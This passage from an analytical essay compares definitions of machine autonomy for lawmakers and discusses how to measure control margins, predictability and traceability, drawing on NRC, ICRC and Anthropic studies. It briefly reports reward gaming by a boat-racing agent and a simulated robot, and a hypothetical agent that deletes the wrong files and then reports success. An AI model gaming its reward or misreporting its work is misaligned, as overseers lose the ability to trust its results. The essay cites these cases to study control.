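Taken loosely, however, the restriction doesn't exclude much. The ministry could not work without paper forms, which someone designed, and most modern markets would stop without telephones. The test should therefore be whether the artefact makes the outcome hard to control, not merely whether the outcome depends on it. If the clerks replaced their forms with ledgers, the ministry would be just as hard to control, because the difficulty comes from its rules and its people. The housing office that sends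 letters overnight passes the test, because the difficulty comes from what the program does while everyone is asleep. A market in which programs trade faster than anyone can react also passes.

The definition should also require the artefact to carry out some part of the process itself, as a program, a drone or a spreading germ does. Otherwise it would include a badly placed steel barrier that traps a crowd, because the barrier is a designed artefact that makes the crush harder to stop. Nobody would call the barrier autonomous, since it only stands in place. This requirement brings back a small part of the operational definition, as a minimum requirement rather than the whole meaning.

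A drafter could define a process as autonomous when a designed artefact carries out part of it and the artefact's actions make the outcome hard for the people involved to control or predict. "The people involved" should mean everyone who could actually change or stop the outcome in time. Otherwise a company could list a safety director on another continent as part of the process and report that a human was in control.

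This narrower definition excludes Winner's main subject. Machines changed both the town with the bypass and the Skolt villages, but the changes were hard to control because they came from thousands of separate purchases and because nobody could easily reverse the changes to buildings and herds. Excluding such cases seems right for a legal definition, since planning and competition law already deal with some of these problems and calling a suburb autonomous would not help a council to run it. Someone writing social criticism could reasonably choose the wider meaning.

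The restriction does not exclude the time-locked vault or the land mine, because both are designed artefacts that act by themselves. Both are also hard to stop once someone has set them. Whether they belong in the definition depends on the criterion for autonomy, not on the kind of thing the drafter applies it to.

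## Choosing between the rival definitions of machine autonomy

The outcome definition is one of several definitions that could decide whether a land mine is autonomous. Its five main rivals are based on human intervention, unexpected events, levels of autonomy, features such as learning, and the ability to plan. Most come from people who had to build or buy machines, and are better suited to that work than to a rule about harm.

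### Working without human intervention

The simplest rival is the operational definition, which Surber words as "any outcome by a machine or software that is created without human intervention". Her source is *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2017), which Christen, Burri and colleagues wrote for officials who buy security robots. They call a robot autonomous if it can "complete a given task without human intervention", even while a human supervises it. By this standard a home heating system is autonomous, because it senses the temperature and switches the heaters on and off.

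The outcome-based definition is easy to apply because an inspector can run the machine and watch what happens, without a theory of intelligence. A manufacturer also can't avoid the definition by replacing software with mechanical parts such as springs.

Defining autonomy as operation without human intervention doesn't separate it from automation, as Roff (2019) objected in *Artificial Intelligence: Power to the People*. A common reply is to apply the definition to each of a machine's functions, so that a car that parks itself has autonomous parking even though a driver does everything else. Roff thinks this changes nothing, since each function still counts as autonomous only because no human intervenes. She is right that the meaning stays the same, but dividing a machine into functions still helps people who draft rules specify which functions matter. A rule on cars might cover steering but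 not windscreen wipers.

Roboticists sometimes add a minimum duration to the definition of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from a definition that requires a machine to work without an operator "for a protracted period of time". This excludes the toaster, which finishes in two minutes, and keeps the mine, which may wait for decades. But it also excludes a trading program that loses a fortune in a second. Speed often prevents people from intervening, so a minimum duration leaves out some of the machines that are hardest to control.

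### Handling events that nobody anticipated

Engineers who build machines for distant places usually want them to do more than run without an operator. In *Autonomous Systems*, Watson and Scheidt (2005) called systems autonomous if they can "change their behavior in response to unanticipated events during operation". Both worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the New Horizons spacecraft. A signal from Earth would take up to four hours to reach the spacecraft at Pluto, so nobody on the ground could steer it around a sudden problem. Space engineers had traditionally dealt with such delays by keeping designs simple, listing every event they could think of and preparing a response to each. Watson and Scheidt expected these lists to become inadequate as missions grew more complex.

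Their account of how such machines work suggests that a drafter could call a machine adaptive if it makes new plans, and merely automated if it only looks up stored ones, however many it has. In a common design, one layer of the control software reacts within seconds to keep the craft stable. Another follows the current plan and can switch to a backup that engineers prepared earlier. A slower layer makes new plans. If a probe is photographing one object and its sensors detect a more interesting one, the planning layer has to replace the old plan with a new one. This test is harder to apply to a neural network, which has no separate store of plans to inspect.

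Most of the difficulty comes from the word "unanticipated", which can be read in two ways. Surber illustrates the definition with a self-driving car that reacts to a traffic jam and a defence system that intercepts a missile. The engineers of both systems expected such events but could not know exactly when or where they would happen. If not knowing those details is enough, a thermostat is also autonomous, because nobody knew exactly when the room would cool. If the event must be of a kind that no engineer considered, a car that handles everything in its test manual is not autonomous.

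Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, point out that engineers try to prepare for every foreseeable event, but their systems will still encounter events that nobody foresaw. The stricter reading therefore applies to real situations. But an inspector cannot list events that nobody anticipated. She could invent some and keep them secret from the manufacturer, but the verdict would then depend on which events she happened to think of.

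Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, emphasised choice. He saw the main benefit of an autonomous system as its ability to explore possible actions and decide "what to do next" with little or no human involvement, even in disorderly and uncertain situations. The system might choose to take a step in solving a problem, shift its attention or adopt a goal, and the choice need not be surprising. Atkinson explained that such systems are hard to test because they can enter a nearly infinite number of states and, with limited time and information, settle for an action that is good enough. He warned that people who constrain a system's behaviour from outside may give up its greatest strength, the ability "to perform in ways we cannot a priori anticipate".

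On this account, buyers are paying for some unpredictability, which brings the adaptive definition close to the outcome definition. The two still differ, because adaptation can make outcomes easier to predict. A car that brakes for a kind of object it has never met has adapted, and although this ability makes its behaviour harder to predict in detail, its passengers can be more confident of arriving safely. Outcomes can also be unpredictable without adaptation. A land mine never adapts, but nobody can say whom it will kill.

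### Levels instead of a dividing line

Because people cannot agree where automation ends, some experts prefer to describe autonomy in degrees. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this approach to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment in the 1970s. In the version that engineers now usually cite, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level six the human has a limited time to veto, and at level ten the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Parasuraman and colleagues later graded four tasks separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For example, a medical scanner can be highly automated in gathering and analysing information while a doctor makes every decision.

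The best-known scale, from the engineering society SAE International, rates cars from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no driver within certain areas or conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. The scale is practical because a driver can learn from the level what she still has to do. It is less clear what the numbers measure. Roff noticed that the US road safety agency described level 0 as "no automation" in a heading and "zero autonomy" in the explanation. The agency also allowed for a person to take over a level 5 car, so even the top level doesn't imply a loss of control.

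Feng and colleagues adapted the idea to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement" and name each level after the user's role. Suppose a user wants a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. As an operator, at level 1, she plans the work and does the searching while the agent suggests search terms. As a collaborator, she divides the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. As a consultant, she comments while the agent leads, and she may no longer be able to take over. As an approver, she is contacted only when the agent is stuck or needs something like a password or her consent. As an observer, at level 5, she can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise change what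 the agent does.

The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from capability. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can affect. A program that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised all day, while one with access to many tools may often stop to ask for advice.

Anyone who copies a level into a contract has to name the scale it comes from. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, compares Feng and colleagues' levels with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, who named their levels after the AI's role. At level 2 of the Morris scale, the AI is a consultant that helps only when someone calls on it, whereas on Feng's scale the consultant is the user and the agent leads. People who adopt a scale can also change it. For example, the summary of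 Feng's levels in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* describes the level 5 user as able only to monitor, which leaves out the off switch, the observer's only means of control.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level by testing it. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its score reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. If not, a user helps more in each round, starting with simple approvals, until the agent passes. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

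This trial has a serious flaw for anyone concerned with safety. An agent that never asks for anything, deletes the wrong files and reports that it has finished would receive a low level, because it fails alone and passes only with a great deal of help. Yet it acted without any user involvement. The trial measures how much an agent can do *well* by itself, which is close to the capability that Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

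Levels of autonomy also don't settle which machines count as autonomous, which is the drafter's main task. Surber observes that degrees reflect the lack of a clear definition without supplying one. A rule that applies only to autonomous machines still needs a cut-off, and the scale gives no reason to set it at level 3 rather than level 4.

### Features such as learning

Surber reports that some experts would call a machine autonomous if it can learn from data or run without outside energy. Her source is again Christen and colleagues, who only wanted to decide which robots their ethics guide should cover. They scored robots as low, medium or high on five features: energy independence, independence from human control, interaction with the surroundings, learning, and mobility. The guide covers any robot that scores high on at least one feature and excludes those that score low on all five. Evaluators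 decide the remaining cases individually.

A procurement officer can answer much of this from a technical specification. But a single feature can be a poor guide to whether people can control a machine. Watson and Scheidt describe a rover that engineers at the Applied Physics Laboratory demonstrated in 1964. It wandered the corridors, found electrical sockets and plugged itself in to recharge. The rover would score high on energy independence, but anyone could have stopped it by shutting a door.

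Learning is no better as a single criterion. Roff distinguishes systems that continue to learn in use from those that developers freeze before release. A frozen system can still surprise its users. If learning in use were the test, a seller could avoid the rule by freezing the software.

The choice of features is also somewhat arbitrary. In their background chapter, Christen and colleagues discuss eight dimensions of autonomy, including the self-organisation of robot swarms. They warn that swarms, whose collective behaviour arises from many small interactions, may be harder to control and predict. But the five features in their scoring table do not include self-organisation, which an inspector could miss by examining one robot at a time.

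Some of the scores depend on what people can do. A robot scores high on learning if humans can explain its behaviour "only with great effort over a long period". Elsewhere in the guide, energy independence raises an ethical concern because people can normally stop a machine by cutting off its power. Both features matter because they limit people's ability to explain or stop a machine.

Christen and colleagues give the land mine a low score for independence from human control. They reason that its explosion is a simple automated response and that the operator made the relevant decision, which was where to put the mine. This is strange, because someone may step on the mine years after the operator has left. The low score is meant for machines under complete human control, with an exception for simple automated responses, and the mine's only action falls under that exception.

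### Composing a course of action

The most demanding rival definition requires a machine to direct itself. Roff quotes it from a 2016 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. Under this definition, an autonomous system pursues its goals by working out several possible plans and choosing one without help. It must do this from what it knows and understands about its surroundings, its own state and the circumstances. Roff infers that the whole system must work without intervention, not just some of its functions, and that it needs some form of intelligence.

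This self-direction definition clearly excludes the toaster and the thermostat, which have no courses of action to compose. It is also the closest of the five to what people mean by a self-governing person. But a drafter would need a way to tell whether a machine understands anything. Roff describes tax software that applies the correct rules when a user clicks "married", without understanding what marriage is. People disagree about whether more advanced systems understand. A manufacturer could therefore admit that its drone picks its own targets, deny that it understands them, and avoid the rule.

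A machine can surprise people without understanding much. In an example Roff takes from OpenAI, researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to circle one part of the course, where it could keep collecting points, and never finished the race. Its developers failed to predict this, whether or not the program understood boats or itself.

Christen and colleagues report that other researchers have a similarly demanding list of requirements for autonomy, which includes the ability to cooperate with humans and other machines. On that view, a robot that could not work with anyone would not count as autonomous, even though people who fear losing control worry about that kind of machine.

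### Three machines under six definitions

The self-driving car in the comparison below is a driverless taxi that works in part of a city. Staff in a control room can order it to pull over. The feature-based verdicts use the five features and scoring rule that Christen and colleagues chose.

| Definition | Toaster | Land mine | Self-driving taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Yes: it ejects the toast by itself | Yes: it explodes with no soldier present | Yes: it drives with nobody at the wheel |
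| Adaptive | No: it repeats one fixed procedure | No: it has one response, to an event its designer foresaw | Yes: it can find a way round an obstacle that nobody listed |
| Graded | Low: the user picks the setting and can cancel | Unclear: nobody can veto the explosion, but the mine has no options to weigh | High: SAE level 4, since it needs no driver within its area |
| Feature-based | No: it scores low on all five features | No: it gives a simple automated response and is not a robot | Yes: it scores high on mobility |
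| Self-direction | No: it has no alternatives to choose from | No: it makes no plan | Probably: it composes and selects manoeuvres, though people dispute whether it understands them |
| Outcome | No: the user can predict the result and stop it early | Yes: nobody can call it back or foresee who will step on it | Depends: staff may be able to stop it, but not in the last second before a crash |

The taxi is autonomous under every definition that clearly classifies it, as most people would say. The outcome definition doesn't clearly classify the taxi without a description of the control room. It does clearly classify the mine, the simplest weapon in the debate, as autonomous. Surber recommends this definition, but that result contradicts her own use of the mine as an example of mere automation.

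A mine that kills a farmer twenty years after a war is a clear case of an outcome that nobody controls, so it would be odd for a definition about control to exclude mines because their mechanism is simple. Many readers will still see the inclusion of mines as a reason to reject the outcome definition. A drafter who wants a rule only for newer weapons can exclude mines by name.

The time-locked bank vault is a more awkward case. It qualifies as autonomous because nobody can open it before morning, even though everyone knows what it will do. Changing "hard to control or predict" to "hard to control and predict" would exclude the vault and keep the mine. But "or" is safer, because "and" would also exclude a machine that predictably does something terrible and that nobody can stop.

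### A property of the machine or a relation to people

These verdicts differ partly because the rival definitions mostly treat autonomy as a property of the machine, while the outcome definition makes it depend also on the people trying to control the outcomes. In the same way, whether a suitcase is too heavy to lift depends on who is lifting it as well as on its weight. Under the outcome definition, whether a machine counts as autonomous can therefore change even if the machine stays the same.

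How hard an outcome is for humans to control can depend on staffing, as with the two housing offices. If the taxi company cuts its supervisors from one per five cars to one per two hundred, the cars still run at SAE level 4, but a taxi that enters a flooded street is under water before anyone answers the alert.

Having people on board does not guarantee control. Christen and colleagues describe the 2008 crash of a US B-2 bomber, whose flight computer wrongly registered a dive during take-off and pitched the nose up by thirty degrees. The pilots did not know what the computer was doing and had no means of taking back control. Hardly anyone would call a bomber with two pilots autonomous, but for those seconds no human controlled its flight.

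The contrast between the definitions is only partial, since Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role. But they grade the role that a developer designed for the user, whatever the user actually does. Someone who clicks "yes" to everything still counts as an approver, and they list this rubber-stamping as an open problem. Brigadier General Henrik Sommer goes further towards treating autonomy as a relation in his preface to *Autonomous Systems: Issues for Defence Policymakers*, a NATO volume that Williams and Scharre edited. He describes autonomy as a capability that exists within an arrangement of organisations, policies, guidance and human control.

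The choice of definition depends on its purpose. An engineer designing a space probe needs the adaptive definition, and a driver needs to know the car's level of automation. Someone writing a rule about harm that people cannot prevent should use the outcome definition, but still require that the artefact does something by itself. The other definitions can still help the drafter spot warning signs. If a machine makes its own plans or runs for weeks without refuelling, the drafter has a reason to check whether anyone can still stop it.

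### Measuring the autonomy of AI agents

The largest body of data on autonomy in use comes from records that Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, keeps on its own product. Its 2026 paper, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, uses "autonomy" informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. It treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together, rather than a fixed property of the model.

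The researchers studied whole sessions in Claude Code, a programming tool, and a sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, they timed each turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the growth was smooth, without a jump at each new model, the researchers concluded that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the tool and given it more ambitious work.

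Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

The experienced users gave the tool more autonomy under the operational definition, but they may have given it less under the outcome definition. Someone who lets the work run, watches it and steps in can have more control than a beginner who approves every command without knowing what it does. The figures are not enough to decide this, because they record how often users interrupted but not whether they did so in time. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

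The researchers had Claude score each action by the customers' agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, then averaged the scores for similar actions. Routine checks on whether a system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. A rule that applied only above a certain autonomy score could therefore cover the routine checks but not the riskier handling of chemicals.

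About 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement. This is probably an overestimate, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The irreversibility figure is closer to what the outcome definition requires, because it concerns what people can still undo.

Anthropic sells these tools, so it benefits commercially from its conclusion that models can handle more autonomy than users grant them. Part of the evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable with its own turn lengths, which measure how long the program ran rather than how hard the task is for a person. The Claude Code results also come mostly from programming,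 where users can test the work before they release it.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also rated how well each user knew the task. One instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about twelve, so the same tool did more on its own for people who knew the task better.

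The experts also coped better when something went wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' sessions ended in success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of the novices'. Capping the number of actions per instruction would reduce autonomy in the operational sense, but it would most restrict the users who were best able to correct the machine.

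## Measuring how hard an outcome is to control or predict

Calling an outcome "hard to control" requires knowing whether people could have stopped it in time. Two judges who measure this separately should get roughly the same answer.

Suppose a program runs the pipes and valves at a small dairy. One night it opens the wrong valve, and cleaning fluid starts to flow towards a tank of milk. One judge calls the outcome hard to control because the night operator could not save the milk. Another disagrees because the manager threw the milk away the next morning, before anyone drank it. The judges agree about the facts, but the first is considering whether the operator could keep the milk from spoiling, and the second whether the manager could keep customers from getting sick.

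Before measuring anything, the judges have to settle which outcome they mean, who is supposed to control or predict it, how much time that person has, and what means she can use. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) organises its practical advice around similar questions about who uses the weapon, with what consequences, and when and how people should control it. At the dairy, the judges could ask whether the night operator can stop the fluid before it reaches the tank, using the switches in the control room. If she has to close the valve by hand at the far end of the building, the answer may change even though the program is the same.

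### The control margin

The control margin is the time until the outcome can no longer be prevented, minus the time someone needs to prevent it:

control margin = time until too late − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

At the dairy, the fluid reaches the tank four minutes after the valve opens. The operator needs three minutes to notice, because the first sign on her screen is a slow change in a flow reading. She takes two more minutes to work out which valve is open, during which the milk spoils, and one more to close it. The margin is 4 − (3 + 2 + 1), or minus two minutes.

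The sum also shows which improvements would help. If the operator could decide instantly, the margin would rise only to zero, and she would close the valve just as the fluid arrived. Training her to decide faster would therefore not save the milk. If she could act instantly, the margin would be minus one minute. An alarm that cut the noticing time to half a minute would raise the margin to plus half a minute. A longer pipe that delayed the fluid by three minutes would raise it to plus one minute without making her any faster.

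Both times in the subtraction have to be measured from the same moment, but engineers use different starting points. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a short definition from an association of industrial equipment users, defines the process safety time as the time from the failure to the hazardous event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a later starting point. Its *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to how workers respond to fires in nuclear plants, measures the available time from the first cue that someone needs to act.

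Either clock works if people use it consistently. Counting from the cue, the dairy operator has one minute left and needs three, so her margin is again minus two. But a careless consultant might start with the four minutes counted from the failure and subtract only the three minutes for deciding and acting. He would report a margin of plus one, and the dairy would believe its operator could save the milk. A contract that sets a minimum margin should therefore specify when the clock starts.

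The measure should also specify when timing ends, since an outcome may become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a lorry driver whose brakes fail on a hill may lose any chance of avoiding a crash half a minute before impact.

In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) applied this kind of reasoning to the design of a chemical plant. They first estimated the time an operator has to respond by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit by the speed at which the reading rises. In one column, the alarm sounded at 0.9 bar above atmospheric pressure, and the design limit was 5.3 bar. The gap is 4.4 bar, so if the pressure rose by 0.22 bar a minute, the operator would have twenty minutes.

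Akintoye and Harrow then simulated the plant, because pressure seldom rises at a steady rate. When they closed a valve at the top of the simulated column, the pressure reached its limit in far less than the 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guideline recommends as a minimum for a safety alarm. Two other faults, an overheating compressor and a falling liquid level, gave the same result. They concluded that none of the three alarms could count as a separate layer of protection, because even if the alarms worked perfectly, operators would have too little time to respond.

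### Testing people as well as machines

We can often calculate from physics how much time people have to prevent an outcome, but it is harder to estimate how much time they need. The company that sells the machine has an interest in keeping that estimate low.

The NRC deals with this by having plants test their crews. Under its review guidance (NRC, 2016), a plant owner who wants to rely on a human action first estimates how long it takes. A separate group then checks the estimate, using at least two methods if the action is complex or the time to spare is short, for example under thirty minutes. The plant's own crews then perform the action in a realistic simulator. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus a safety allowance must be less than the time available.

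The requirement for every crew matters because the average margin can be positive even when one crew fails. If the dairy's day operator has a margin of plus three minutes and the night operator has minus two, the average is positive, but the milk still spoils at night. The 2007 guide similarly distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that a crew completes once in three attempts is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under varying conditions. A rule that a human must be "able to intervene" requires only that intervention be feasible.

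The operator's workload also affects the result. The NRC warns that too much work can delay a task until it is too late, and that too little causes inattention, especially in highly automated plants where operators mostly watch. The dairy's operator may therefore become slower to notice faults as the program makes fewer of them. A test will overstate her margin if she knows that a fault is coming.

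When a crew is too slow, the NRC advises plant owners to consider automation. At the dairy, a sensor could detect cleaning fluid in the pipe and close the valve within seconds. The dairy would then be more autonomous under the operational definition, but the people who run it would have more control over whether the milk spoils, because they would have arranged in advance for the valve to close. They would have less control over whether production stops, since a faulty sensor could now stop it before anyone could object. The judges would have to calculate a margin for that outcome too.

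### Having enough different responses

Having time to intervene helps an operator only if some available action would improve the outcome. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes this point in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical study of human control over weapons and civilian robots. The ICRC says a supervisor needs to know what is going on and to have both enough time to intervene and a way to do so. Even then, intervening can make things worse. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a self-driving car that stops suddenly on a busy motorway may cause a crash.

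W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Under his law of requisite variety, people need enough different responses for the different things that can go wrong. If two faults need different treatment and an operator can respond in only one way, she will get at least one of them wrong.

Suppose that nine different faults can occur, that an operator has three possible responses, and that the same response never produces the same result for two different faults. Whichever responses she chooses, the nine faults will lead to at least three different results. If only one result is acceptable, she cannot always achieve it. She would need at least nine responses for that, and even those might not include one that produces the acceptable result for every fault.

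People often quote the law as if a controller always needed as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that this is false, because some disturbances die away by themselves. It writes the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances and V(R) the variety of responses, all on a logarithmic scale. K is the variety that the system absorbs without help, as thick walls absorb a cold night and spare the householder from adjusting the heating. A bacterium gets by with only two actions, moving about at random more or moving less, in surroundings full of different foods and poisons.

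The law helps to explain when an off switch is enough. Switching off a toaster deals with a jam, burning bread or smoke because "off" is an acceptable result whichever fault occurs. In an aircraft, "off" is almost never acceptable. Anyone judging controllability should therefore list the faults that matter and check that the operator has an acceptable response to each before calculating the margins, because a fault with no acceptable response is uncontrollable however much time the operator has.

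### How far ahead people can predict

The natural way to measure how hard an outcome is to predict is by its prediction horizon, the longest time ahead for which a forecast stays accurate enough. Even some very simple processes have a horizon that more data and better instruments cannot extend indefinitely.

A simple rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to each result. The rule contains no chance and no hidden parts, and anyone with a calculator can follow it. Starting from 0.300, the first three results are 0.840, 0.538 and 0.994.

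Now suppose the true starting number was 0.301, but someone measured it as 0.300. The first three true values are 0.842, 0.533 and 0.996, so the forecast still looks good. But after eight steps the forecast is 0.448 and the true value is 0.719. The error has grown 271-fold, from 0.001 to 0.271.

The error does not grow at every step. It shrinks when x is close to one half and can grow almost fourfold when x is close to 0 or 1. On average it roughly doubles, and eight doublings multiply it by 256, which is close to what happened here. Once the error is as large as the whole range of possible values, the forecast is no better than a guess. The horizon is therefore roughly the number of doublings that takes the first error up to the largest error anyone can tolerate:

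number of steps ≈ log₂(tolerable error ÷ first error)

If an error doubles at each step, an error of one in a million makes the forecast useless after about twenty steps, because twenty doublings multiply it by just over a million. An instrument a million times more precise would reduce the initial error to one in a million million, but the forecast would last about forty steps, only twice as long.

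In other processes, errors grow at a steady rate. A clock that loses one second a day loses about thirty seconds in a month, and a clock a million times more accurate would stay within the same error for a million times as long. So a judge who finds a poor forecast should ask how fast the errors grow. If they grow steadily, like the clock's, it is fair to tell the owner to measure better. If they keep doubling, better measurement will help little, and the owner will have to check the process more often or let it run unattended for less time.

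Even the doubling process is partly predictable. In the long run, for almost every starting number, about half of the results fall below 0.5, so the proportion of low results can be forecast even though the twentieth result can't. Because predictability depends on the level of detail, the judges have to fix that level before they test a forecast. They could decide how close counts as correct, ask the people in charge to write down what will happen in the next hour, and compare a hundred such forecasts with the events.

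### What the ICRC means by predictable

The ICRC's analysis is also based on the idea that someone can know a rule exactly without knowing what it will lead to. It distinguishes narrow predictability, which is knowing how a system carries out its task, from broad predictability, which is knowing what will happen when someone uses it. Reliability is a separate measure of how often the system fails.

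The ICRC's example is an anti-personnel mine, which may be highly reliable because it explodes every time something heavy enough presses on it. It is also predictable in the narrow sense, because people know what sets it off. But it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because they don't know who will step on it or when. The ICRC finds the same combination in a type of loitering weapon, which is a cross between a missile and a drone. It circles until it detects a certain type of radar, then dives at it. The user does not know which radar it will hit, where, or whether civilians will be nearby.

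The outcome definition needs the broad sense because it concerns outcomes. A manufacturer who proves that its weapon follows a simple, published rule has not shown that people can predict or control the outcomes of using it.

Machine learning can also make a system unpredictable in the narrow sense. The ICRC describes a case in which developers rewarded a simulated six-legged robot for walking with as little foot contact with the ground as possible. The robot learned to flip over and walk on its elbows, so its feet never touched the ground. The developers knew the goal and the training method but did not foresee how the robot would walk.

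The ICRC says that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to some degree because their surroundings trigger them. This is true, but it also applies to a thermostat, so it is too weak to classify technologies. A drafter still needs to specify a time horizon, a level of detail and a success rate for predicting or controlling the outcome.

To make outcomes more predictable without changing the machine, the ICRC recommends limiting its task, its surroundings, the area it covers and how long it runs. Suppose a loitering weapon searches a hundred square kilometres of coast for six hours. It may pass dozens of radars, including one at a civilian airport. If its crew confines it to a small patch of open sea for ten minutes, the only radar it is likely to meet may be on the warship they have already identified. The crew can then predict with some confidence what the weapon will hit, even though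 its software is the same.

Each limit reduces a different source of surprise. A narrow task limits what the machine might do, a small area limits what it might meet, and a short running time leaves less time for the surroundings or the errors to change. The ICRC reports that armies already use most of their autonomous weapons this way, mainly to protect ships, bases and territory against incoming projectiles, usually for limited periods and in places with few civilians.

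Boulanin and colleagues combine such limits with two other kinds of measure. Users can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out during an operation, and they can supervise the weapon and intervene. The limits and the control of surroundings mostly improve prediction, while supervision improves the control margin. An army with no radio link to its weapon has no control margin after launch, but it can still make the outcome more predictable by restricting where and for how long the weapon searches.

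These measures help less when a system operates around other machines. At a 2017 forum, the philosopher Patrick Lin described two pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of a textbook into the millions of dollars. Each program might have passed any test run on it alone. In the same talk, recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Lin warned that unpredictability compounds when two autonomous systems interact for the first time.

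At the same forum, Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, said that systems expand and change over time, which can make them "difficult to control or predict". A measurement should therefore have an expiry date. The NRC asks plant owners to keep monitoring whether operators can still act in time, because changes to equipment, procedures or training can affect the result.

### When control and prediction come apart

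Predicting an outcome and controlling it are different abilities. An official who runs a lottery's random number generator cannot predict the next number, but she can switch the machine off before the draw. Suppose a bank customer confirms a transfer that nobody can revoke, then realises an hour later that he typed the wrong account number. He knows how much money will arrive, in which account and on what day, but he cannot stop it.

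If the definition says "hard to control *or* predict", it covers both the generator and the transfer. With "and", it covers neither.

The "or" in "hard to control or predict" seems to make the definition cover every lottery machine and every music player that shuffles songs. Specifying the outcome properly removes much of this problem. A lottery official can't predict which number will come up, but she can predict that the machine will draw one number from the permitted range and that no number will come up much more often than the others in the long run. If that is the outcome that matters to the public, the machine is predictable enough for the definition to exclude it. The definition would cover the machine if the number decided something that people needed to know in advance, such as which hospital ward would lose power.

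Using "and" causes a worse problem, because the definition then excludes machines that nobody can stop but whose harm is predictable. A manufacturer could even escape the definition by publishing an accurate forecast of the damage without changing the machine.

A drafter who chooses "or" should still ask the judges to report separately how hard the outcome is to control and how hard it is to predict, because the two problems need different fixes. The lottery official already has a stop button, so adding one wouldn't help. A better forecast wouldn't help the bank's customer, who needs a delay between confirming the transfer and sending the money.

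But prediction can sometimes improve control. If the dairy's engineers could tell three minutes in advance that the valve would open wrongly, the operator would have time to decide and act before any fluid moved. The ICRC notes that supervisors need this kind of foresight to judge when to intervene. A forecast helps only if it comes early enough for them to decide and act, so a ten-second warning would not help an operator who needs three minutes.

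### Explaining an outcome afterwards

Traceability is how well people can explain an outcome after it has happened, including which human choices helped cause it. It is separate from prediction. For example, anyone who recorded the exact starting number can repeat every step of the rule 4x(1 − x) and show how it reached 0.719, even though nobody who knew the starting number only roughly could have predicted that result.

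In 2018 Surber claimed that people cannot comprehend why deep learning produces the outcomes it does. The ICRC took almost the same view in 2019. It accepted that users could question machine learning systems that store what they learn in an organised form, but it called neural networks "black boxes" and said attempts to look inside them were at an early stage. It compared one kind of learning to a drop of water landing on an unknown mountain. An observer can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but cannot retrace its route.

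Researchers have since traced parts of such routes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a Claude model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a pattern of internal activity that represented Texas and seemed to link the question to the answer. To test this, they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Their explanation had predicted this change, which was evidence that the pattern helped cause the answer and didn't merely accompany it.

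So Surber's claim is false as a general statement about deep learning, but a weaker version holds. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the explanations covered only part of what the model did. Each explanation took hours to work out, even for a short prompt. An investigator with a month to study one disputed answer might learn a good deal, but a company whose model gives a million answers a day could not check them all this way.

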